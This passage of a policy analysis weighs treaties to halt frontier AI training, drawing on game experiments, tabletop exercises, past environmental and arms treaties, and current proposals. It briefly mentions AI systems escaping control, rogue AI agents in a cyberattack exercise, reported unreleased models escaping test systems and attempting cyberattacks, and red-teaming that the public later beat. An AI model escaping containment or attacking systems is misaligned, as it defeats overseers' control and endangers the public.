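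These rates are weak evidence about strategy. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, its choices changed depending on which letter stood for safe development. Stronger models would presumably understand the race better.

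Huynh and colleagues tested five models in the collective-risk game. Four of the five contributed even when missing the target carried no danger, so contributing could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which strategy paid better at each level of risk, but this barely changed what they contributed. In mixed groups, a group giving exactly enough could miss the target if one model stopped contributing in the last round, while a group that had given more than it needed could still reach it. An AI treaty that sets its limit exactly at the estimated danger point would have no margin for a similar loss.

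More capable reasoning may not improve cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models trained to reason at length cooperated less in public goods games, in which contributions benefit the whole group equally. A government that took advice from such a model might calculate its own interest better but end up with a worse joint result.

### From students to governments

Experiments with students playing for €20 can test whether people follow a line of reasoning under conditions designed to make it work. If half the groups miss a target that all their members should want, a treaty that depends on everyone seeing the common interest is fragile. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence than failure, because the experimenter fixes the payoffs and tells everyone the odds. These experiments cannot show whether the US and Chinese governments are in a prisoner's dilemma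 or a trust dilemma, since that depends on what the governments believe about AI.

Governments also differ from students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. They can negotiate for years and impose sanctions, but they face elections and domestic rivals. Most of the games use six or ten equal players, whereas a halt might have two unequal ones. When *Resource heterogeneity* gave players different starting sums, from €20 to €60, they shared the effort unfairly. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski maintains that the game captures the basic interaction in climate negotiations and warns against dismissing it. His claim seems right for the problem of who pays, but it is less convincing for secret cheating, which is impossible in the collective-risk game because every player sees what the others have given.

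Tabletop exercises offer less experimental control than laboratory experiments but more realistic decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president after learning that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. People with the same briefing thus disagreed about which game they were playing, as one would expect from the race models.

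Who proposes the pause may matter too. In one exercise based on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States led an agreement to pause, and the human players kept control of AI easily. In another, China was the cautious government and could not get a pause, because it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. These were single games with assigned roles, so they are closer to illustrations than to evidence. Their results do match the models, in which the less frightened government decides whether a halt happens. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years, but its evidence is the experience of the people who ran them.

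Other exercises simulate the response to a crisis. In a scenario on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A government that found a suspicious data centre during a halt could be just as divided about what it was. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, so the parties to a halt would have to agree in advance how to respond to a breach.

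## What past treaties show about compliance, depth and enforcement

Governments seem to keep most of the treaties they sign, and they rarely punish each other for breaches. But they mostly sign treaties they expect to keep, so this record may be weak evidence that they would not secretly cheat on a halt to frontier AI training.

### Why high compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments that cannot punish cheating may limit themselves to treaties that give nobody much reason to cheat, so high compliance does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A board member finds about as few mistakes at its concerts as in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money, overlooking that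 the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

In the paper's model, deeper tariff cuts need longer retaliation to enforce them. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

A two-country version of the pollution game from the coalition models shows why. Without a treaty, each country makes an effort of 1, while the best joint outcome is an effort of 2 each. The last column gives the discount factor each country needs to comply if the other responds to cheating one period later by abandoning the treaty for good.

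| How far the treaty goes towards the best outcome | Share of the possible gain | Temptation to cheat, compared with a full treaty | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

A treaty that goes a tenth of the way to full cooperation captures almost a fifth of the gain, and a country gains almost nothing by cheating on it. Good compliance with a hundred such treaties is therefore weak evidence that countries would comply with one that goes all the way. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling slightly above the largest training runs their companies were already planning, both would probably comply without inspectors.

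Downs and colleagues then look for deep treaties that survive without enforcement, and find few. As trade rules have become much stricter, governments have also strengthened their enforcement. Under the earlier world trade rules, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), set up in 1995, adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects.

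The paper is a response to what it calls the managerial school, whose best-known statement is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). In this school's view, governments often break treaties without deciding to, because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. It therefore favours consultation and technical help over sanctions, which it considers costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

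They wrote three years before their critics, so the article doesn't answer them directly, but it contains a partial answer. They argue that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, because a statistician would have to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore take as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and give reasons. Officials don't have time to recalculate the national interest every day, so they follow the rule, and anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade colleagues who are used to following it.

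A treaty also changes how other states react to the same action. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system without a treaty, Chayes and Chayes expect that the United States would have built its own or made some other military move. Building the system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas of the relationship and damaged cooperation for years. By the same reasoning, a treaty to halt frontier AI training would lower T, the payoff from racing alone, even if it contained no sanctions.

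This effect is real but probably small compared with what a country could gain by winning an AI race. The argument from official routine also fits some duties much better than others. A ministry can file emissions reports out of habit, but a head of government would personally decide whether to keep the country's most valuable research programme closed for another year.

Oil tankers show how transparency and punishment can work together. International rules limited what tankers could discharge at sea from 1954, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which reduced a ship's cargo and cost owners money. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists credit the improvement to transparency, since an inspector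 can see a tank more easily than a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues point out that the inspector could also keep the ship in port. This is a modest argument for AI rules about equipment, such as chips, rather than conduct.

### What 53 treaties achieved

Case studies can support either side, so a broad count of results is useful. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the largest such count in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

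Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions and expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Mechanisms for transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better, and Poirier told Nautilus that those with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds.

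This evidence favours Downs and colleagues over the managerial school and is mildly encouraging for a halt between two or three states. But the sample covers only treaties among three or more countries, so it leaves out the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a halt between Washington and Beijing.

The researchers also converted every result into a Z-statistic, the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty. This lets them compare results on child labour with results on air pollution. But a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect shows up in the data, so a tiny effect in a huge data set can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

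Selection is a problem here too. Governments may attach sanctions to the treaties they care most about, which would have worked better even without them. The finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour has a similar weakness. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit.

The exception for trade looks sound. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, an analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, finds a positive effect on average, though the individual estimates differ widely. Trade treaties worked in Hoffman's data whether or not they contained enforcement mechanisms. This seems to contradict the link between depth and enforcement, but a count of formal mechanisms misses enforcement by governments acting on their own. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened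 retaliation in half of the disputes it took to the world trade body, without waiting for that body's permission.

Trade retaliation also has the advantage that a country can aim a tariff at the offender alone, which few other penalties allow. For example, a state that answers a secret training run by resuming its own training endangers everyone, including itself.

### Ozone: a treaty its leader would have kept alone

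Diplomats often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as proof that the world can agree to give up a dangerous technology. It restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and emissions of these chemicals have fallen by more than 95%. The coalition models predict that only a few countries will join a treaty when there is so much to gain from cooperation, so Montreal looks like a serious counterexample.

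Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains it with US government figures from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Loss of ozone by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Loss of ozone by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

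Cutting CFCs on its own would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times the costs. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the models did not predict that it would hold back. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

The bottom row shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. By 2100, cutting alone would have saved almost none of the ozone layer, because other countries' emissions would have grown. Their participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States, about a hundred times what it expected to spend on its own cuts. A leading AI power that paused alone because it feared its own systems would be in a similar position. It would gain time, but the final outcome would depend on others.

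The balance of costs and benefits was less favourable for other countries. The European Community wanted only a freeze, partly to protect its chemical industry, and the final 50% cut was a compromise between that and an American proposal for a 95% cut. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with $400 million. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which made free riding less attractive.

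Since all these things happened together, we cannot tell from one case which mattered most. Sunstein emphasises national costs and benefits, and notes that Barrett gives more weight to enforcement and to the danger that production would move to countries outside the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, had dismissed the ozone hypothesis as speculative in the 1970s, but by 1986 it supported an international freeze. It was making progress on substitutes and stood to sell more of them if the whole world had to switch.

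The treaty's depth is also uncertain. Downs and colleagues cite research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that Montreal mostly wrote down cuts that governments were already prepared to make. Yet the period before a treaty is a poor guide to what would have happened without it. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) finds evidence that producers raised world output before the talks, because larger past production could win a country a higher baseline for its cuts. Negotiators of an AI halt should expect the same if allowances depend on existing models or chips, since governments would then have good reason to train and buy as much as possible before signing.

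The Montreal Protocol also supports one claim of the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes argue that a loose first agreement can be the start of more serious efforts, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs. By then substitutes were available, and Britain's main producer, which had long resisted controls, saw a market in them. A modest first AI agreement might deepen in the same way if something reduced, over time, what states lose by stopping. Otherwise, the growing value of better models would make deepening it harder.

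### Kyoto: full compliance and little change

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries between 2008 and 2012. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final data and found that all 36 countries that fully took part complied. Nine of them emitted more than they had promised but made up the difference with carbon credits, as the rules allowed.

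Together the parties beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion to "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industries had collapsed. Rules for counting forests and farmland account for another 0.4 billion. If neither is counted, the group narrowly missed its target. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had already concluded that the parties would probably meet their joint target with virtually no effort.

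The list of 36 also leaves out the countries that would have found the treaty hardest to comply with. The United States would have had to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level while its economy was growing. One influential estimate put the cost at $325 billion, against $21 billion for Montreal, and many analysts expected the benefits to the country to be much smaller than the cost. In 1997, months before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that harmed the economy or exempted developing countries. Canada ratified but was far above its limit. In 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, which saved it from having to buy large numbers of credits. It left before the final accounts, so it is not counted as having failed to comply.

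The countries that stayed in the treaty had easier targets than it seemed. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen to about 70% of it. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8% when it had already cut them by 10% after absorbing East Germany. Russia's spare allowances were worth billions of dollars, which helps explain why it ratified the treaty and brought it into force in 2005. The coalition literature has a similar result, in which payments and uneven burdens enlarge a treaty by adding members that contribute little.

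Kyoto therefore fits the models well, since it bound countries that had to do little and lost those that had to do a lot. Rival explanations fit almost as well. The 2008 recession lowered emissions, European voters cared about the climate, and the treaty contained no trade penalties. Sunstein also doubts that Kyoto would have been a good bargain even if everyone had complied. If he is right, its failure to attract the United States is weak evidence about better-designed treaties. Likewise, if governments rejected a badly designed halt, such as a ten-year ban on all frontier research, that would not show that they would reject a two-year cap.

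### Arms limits between rivals

Arms control resembles a halt more closely, because the parties are military rivals and no court has authority over them. The early agreements were shallow. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the number each side had or was already building. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of strategic weapons grow by 50% to 70% by 1985.

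The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was the most ambitious treaty of its period and had the most cheating. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. The historian Robert Kaufman, quoted in the paper, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding to many of those it knew about.

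Three later treaties were deeper. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, another treaty reduced conventional forces in Europe, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40%. None had an outside enforcer. Downs and colleagues were unsure how to interpret them in 1996, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and its successor might have disarmed anyway.

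None of the three treaties binds Washington and Moscow thirty years later. START ran its full term and expired in 2009. Russia stopped applying the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and formally left in 2023. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Still, deep limits between rivals lasted for 15 to 30 years, far longer than any proposed AI halt needs to last.

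The end of the INF Treaty is less encouraging. Its on-site inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew five years later. The delay mattered little, because a few dozen extra missiles could not disarm a nuclear power. In Gan's baseline model of an AI halt, however, the response window is 12 months at most, so a five-year delay would be too long.

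### Inspections that expose the inspected state

Governments have rarely agreed to spend less on weapons, though almost everyone would be better off if they did. Coe and Vaynman blame the risk that inspections pose to the inspected state's security, which Gan's model leaves out. If inspections thorough enough to verify compliance would also help an enemy attack, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition among great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

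This account suggests that arms control should be most feasible where inspectors can count something without learning how to destroy or copy it. New START, the American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed this kind of counting. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could keep the warheads under covers that hid their design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Neither lost much security, since both had submarines at sea that inspectors could not locate.

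The treaty weakened in stages:

1. Both sides paused inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 they extended the treaty to February 2026, the only extension its terms allowed.
2. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling.
3. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension invalid. Over the next few months it stopped sending Russia its own data and notifications, and offered to resume if Russia did.
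4. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready to replace it.

The American response was close to what theorists recommend: it was proportionate and reversible, and it denied Russia information without adding warheads. But it failed to bring Russia back, because Russia's reasons had little to do with nuclear weapons. A government may value a halt and still use it as leverage in a dispute over something else, which for the United States and China could easily be Taiwan.

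As far as each side could tell, the limits held for almost six years after inspections stopped. Satellites can detect missile silos and submarine bases, and a large build-up takes years, so neither side needed inspectors to rule out a sudden decisive advantage. Under a halt, satellites could find large data centres but could not show what the chips were doing, and a forbidden training run might take only months. If one party suspended inspections, the other probably could not safely wait nearly as long.

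The expiry also fits the point from repeated-game theory that a fixed-term treaty needs an agreed next step. Governments had known the final date for five years but had no replacement in place when it came.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or refrigerants

Inspecting AI may reveal more than inspecting missiles. Knowing how many warheads sit on a missile does not help a rival build a better missile, but a rival that learns how a laboratory trains its models can use the knowledge immediately, and stolen model weights would be even more useful. The security risk therefore falls mainly on the side that is ahead. Inspections could reduce this risk by proving a single fact, such as that a group of chips has not run a large training job, while hiding everything else, much as covers over warheads do. New START's negotiators could build on decades of earlier inspections, but nobody has comparable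 experience with data centres.

AI also has customers. Nobody made money by launching strategic missiles, and the companies that built them could sell governments something else. CFCs had customers too, but they accounted for a small share of DuPont's business, and the customers mostly wanted to keep food cold and would buy any chemical that did so. A halt would not destroy the AI industry, because companies could still sell their existing models, but it would remove the prospect of better ones, which investors are paying for and which has no obvious substitute.

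AI knowledge also spreads quickly. Bomb programmes, by contrast, need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easy to trace and have not become six times cheaper to use every year. These differences are a strong reason to expect a halt to last less time than the arms treaties did, even if both parties behave equally well.

An AI system that escaped control, however, would also threaten its own makers, just as CFCs threatened Americans with skin cancer. A missile threatens the country it is aimed at, so each side in the Cold War wanted the other to disarm more than it wanted to disarm itself. If governments saw AI as a danger to themselves, a halt would look more like the Montreal Protocol than START, and the leading state might want it most.

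The ozone case shows how a government can come to see strict controls as worth their cost. Ronald Reagan's administration was divided over them until its Council of Economic Advisers calculated that the benefits of preventing deaths would far outweigh the costs. That was 13 years after two chemists first described the danger, and two years after researchers reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. If governments wait for equally visible evidence of the danger from AI, it may come from a system that is already out of control.

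## Treaty designs that enlarge a coalition, and the AI halts proposed so far

The Montreal Protocol used four devices to attract and keep members: a minimum number of ratifications before it took effect, trade restrictions on outsiders, payments to poorer members and regular reviews. Economists have studied each device separately, and proposals for an AI halt now draw on all four.

### Starting only when enough states have joined

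A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states, or states responsible for a set share of the problem, have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions.

The clause changes what a hesitant government gets if it refuses to join. In the ten-country pollution example, the tenth country gets 50 by joining and 81.5 by staying out if the other nine go ahead without it. If the treaty cannot start without all ten, the tenth country gets only 9.5 by staying out.

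This threat is weak, however, for the same reason as the threat to disband after a departure. The other nine would do much better with a treaty of their own than with none, so they have good reason to amend the clause. Amending a signed text takes time and may need new votes in national parliaments, which gives the clause some force. But the clause has no effect once the treaty has started, as when Canada left Kyoto and the rest carried on.

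A clause can also name the states that must join before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it has never come into force. Even one indispensable state can demand concessions in return for joining. After the United States abandoned Kyoto, the treaty could not reach its 55% emissions threshold without Russia. The European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization in May 2004, and Russia ratified Kyoto that November.

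A ratification requirement should work better for a halt between the United States and China. If both must ratify before either has to stop, a government can sign without risking S, the payoff from pausing while the rival races. Neither would want to waive the condition, because neither wants to pause alone. This solves the problem of who goes first, but it doesn't protect against secret cheating later. Requiring a third or fourth state to ratify would let each of them demand concessions first, so a state should be added only if it could soon threaten the halt.

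### Penalties for staying out

Barrett showed in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) that a credible threat to stop trading with countries outside a treaty can sustain full cooperation, in which case no country has to carry out the threat.

In the yes-or-no game, for example, each of ten countries loses 5 by pausing, and each one that pauses gives 2 to every country. Suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.5 to each of them, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. The table compares a country's two options, counting lost trade as a cost.

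| Countries already in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

Without the penalty, the last country would get 18 by staying out, so the treaty could never reach ten members. With it, the remaining countries join once eight have joined. But the penalty also makes a small treaty less attractive to join, because a country that joins three others gains three trading partners and loses six. The treaty therefore needs a minimum-participation clause to get past the tipping point. In this example, a minimum of nine countries would be enough.

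The example leaves out whether the members would stop trading with a holdout. If nine members refuse to trade with a single holdout, each member loses 0.5, so if the holdout doesn't give in, they would rather resume trading. A penalty that harms those who impose it has the same defect as the threat to race forever in the repeated game.

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes small tariffs on non-members, which can benefit a large economy that imposes them because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. He simulated 15 regions that could join a club with an agreed carbon price and a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, no club did much better than regions acting alone. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to get nearly all the regions to join. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough.

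Trade penalties can support treaties that require moderate emissions cuts but not very deep ones, because the cost of cutting emissions grows faster than the loss from a tariff. If the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, a carbon price four times as high costs a member about 16 times as much, while an outsider's loss from a tariff rises at most in proportion to the tariff. Nordhaus's scheme would also need changes to international trade law, and it works less well if outsiders retaliate.

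A tariff may be too weak to enforce an AI halt. Suppose a country earns 15% of its income by exporting to the club. A 10% tariff can cost it at most 1.5% of its income, since it could cut its prices by the amount of the tariff and sell as much as before. A government that expects AI to add more than that to its growth, or to decide the military balance, would pay the tariff and keep training.

Refusing to sell chips is a better penalty than a tariff. It slows the offender's training directly, so a government that fears the offender's AI wants to impose the penalty even though its own chip makers lose sales. But a state can only threaten to withhold what it still supplies. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips again in November, including access to chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military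 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200s it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own chips. If so, withholding H200s would be a weak threat, and lifting the existing limits would be a more valuable offer.

China can also impose penalties. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which many industries need, and in 2025 it restricted their export during its trade dispute with the United States. A general trade penalty between the two largest economies would hurt both badly, and each government would have to guess which of them would back down first.

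### Paying states to join

When countries differ, a payment can bring in a country that would otherwise lose by joining, as in the weakest-link game. When countries are similar, payments have a problem that Carraro and Siniscalco identified in 1993. In the pollution example, three countries sign and get 11.5 each, while an outsider gets 15.5. A group of four earns 56 in total. The three could give the fourth 15.5 of that for joining and keep 13.5 each, so everybody would be at least as well off.

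Any of the original three members would now gain by leaving, because it would get 15.5 as the outsider to a group of three instead of 13.5. Giving all four 15.5 to keep them in would take 62, more than the group earns. Payments enlarge this coalition only if the original members have committed to stay, and a self-enforcing treaty has to work without such a commitment.

A coalition can encourage members to stay by sharing benefits that they would lose if they left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Richer members would also pay most of the cost of monitoring, which is highest at the beginning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar bargain, offering help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear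 weapons.

This should appeal to countries with little computing power of their own. It offers less to a state that can already download good open-weight models, and almost nothing to the United States, which would be supplying the benefit. Shared chips could also be used for a breakout, so the coalition would have to supervise them. And if the size of a payment depends on how threatening a state's programme looks, governments have a reason to build threatening programmes before they negotiate.

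### How long the treaty lasts

In the model in Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), members choose how long their treaty lasts. As in Harstad's work on free riding, countries invest little in green technology when a treaty is short. Only a large coalition commits to a long treaty, so a country joins to avoid the series of short, inefficient treaties that everyone, itself included, would face if it stayed out.

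A short AI halt would have the opposite effect on investment, because a government expecting a new negotiation in a year would want more chips to strengthen its position in the talks and shorten its own breakout time. The threat of a short treaty might still persuade a state to join, since both sides would dislike an arms race in chips. But carrying out the threat would leave both with more unused computing power when the halt ended. The Battaglini and Harstad mechanism therefore applies to AI only if the halt also limits chips.

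A treaty must also specify what ends it. Finke graded seven kinds of condition for relaxing a cap on training computation by four criteria: whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
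|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so only a joint decision ends the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
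| Conditions that the parties write later | – | – | High | Medium |

The condition that tracks the danger best has almost no precedent, and nobody has worked out how to judge whether it has been met. Finke gives an example of a misleading safety test. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early. Companies with a lot to gain if the limit were relaxed would also work hard to pass whatever test the parties wrote.

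Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them within that time, they can extend the halt by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice period is meant to give members enough warning to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the chips for a training run at the limit.

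If no outsider could do that, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty, which a party could not leave for about 14 years, was relatively successful. That precedent is shaky, since Downs and colleagues describe the treaty as having the most cheating of any in its period.

The rule for what happens when the parties disagree matters more than the exact length of the halt. If a halt ends unless both governments renew it, the less worried government can end it by doing nothing. If it continues until both agree to relax it, the more worried government can prolong it by withholding agreement. The United States and China will therefore probably disagree about this rule for as long as they disagree about the danger. A compromise would be to extend the halt automatically for a short time, say a year, while they negotiated.

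### The proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal. It caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup>. It also requires any cluster larger than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would handle daily operations. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, wherever it took place.

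The deadlines are short, which is sensible given the shrinking response window. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

The voting rules undo much of this. The Council acts only by consensus, even when ordering an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. Any party with credible evidence may also act without waiting for the Council. It would normally begin with sanctions and could go as far as cyberattacks, seizing chips or military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such actions as provocations.

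Neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that last promise while the other is bombing its data centres. The threat of force might be credible against a small state, but what deters each of the two main parties is the prospect that the other would resume training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty.

The treaty has no end date, and the parties would review it every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards. No great power that wanted to leave in order to train would give up its clusters first. The clause might discourage smaller states from leaving, but for the United States and China it in effect rules out lawful withdrawal. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger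 option, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters. That would also let either side disarm the other by mistake or in bad faith.

The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026, is much longer than Gan's baseline halt could last. It would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power than Gan assumes, and an agreed plan for resuming training.

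Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China, as the follower, will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. In the race models, the threat lowers R, China's payoff if both sides race. If China expects 3 from an open race and 2.5 from a halt, it refuses the halt, but it accepts if throttling would lower the value of the race to 2.

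The threat also gives China a reason to keep the deal, because a breach would bring back a race on worse terms. With T at 5, the halt is stable if δ<sup>L</sup> is at least 0.83, where δ is the discount factor and L is the number of periods before the United States responds. But the threat works only if China believes the United States would carry it out after a refusal and hold back after an agreement. The United States tightened its chip limits in the same week the two presidents met in November, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the throttling will come whether or not China signs a deal.

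Goldstein and Salib recount that Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, *We must pace the frontier*, followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from companies' closed test systems and attempted cyberattacks. Pachocki's limit on perplexity comes closest to concrete terms for such pacing.

Companies in one country can be held to an agreement more easily than states can, because their government can turn a voluntary promise into law and fine whoever breaks it. Until it does, each company is tempted to free-ride while the others slow down, and an agreement among competitors might break competition law. An American slowdown without China could also backfire, as the one-sided risk cap did in Gan's simulations.

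The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to raise pacing in its September talks with China. It argued that important players might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility. It also argued that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Self-interest can motivate a deal, but in a trust dilemma each side must also expect the other to comply, and without trust that expectation has to come from inspections.

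The table compares the proposals. Entries in italics follow from a proposal's logic and are not terms that it lays down.

| Proposal | Who must join | What a violator loses | Who detects a breach | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Trade, then chips, and as a last resort its data centres | A joint technical body and both countries' intelligence agencies | No end date, with a review every three years |
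| Plan A | The United States and China | *The other side's restraint* | *The two governments* | The pause lasts five years |
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | *Its protection from throttling* | *The two governments* | *When either side stops keeping the bargain* |
| Amodei's call, with Pachocki's limit | Leading AI companies | *Its rivals' restraint and some public trust* | *Rivals, using shared measurements* | When developers reach an agreed milestone in safety |
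| Finke | NATO members and China | Mainly its reputation | *The parties* | After five years, or seven if the parties extend it |

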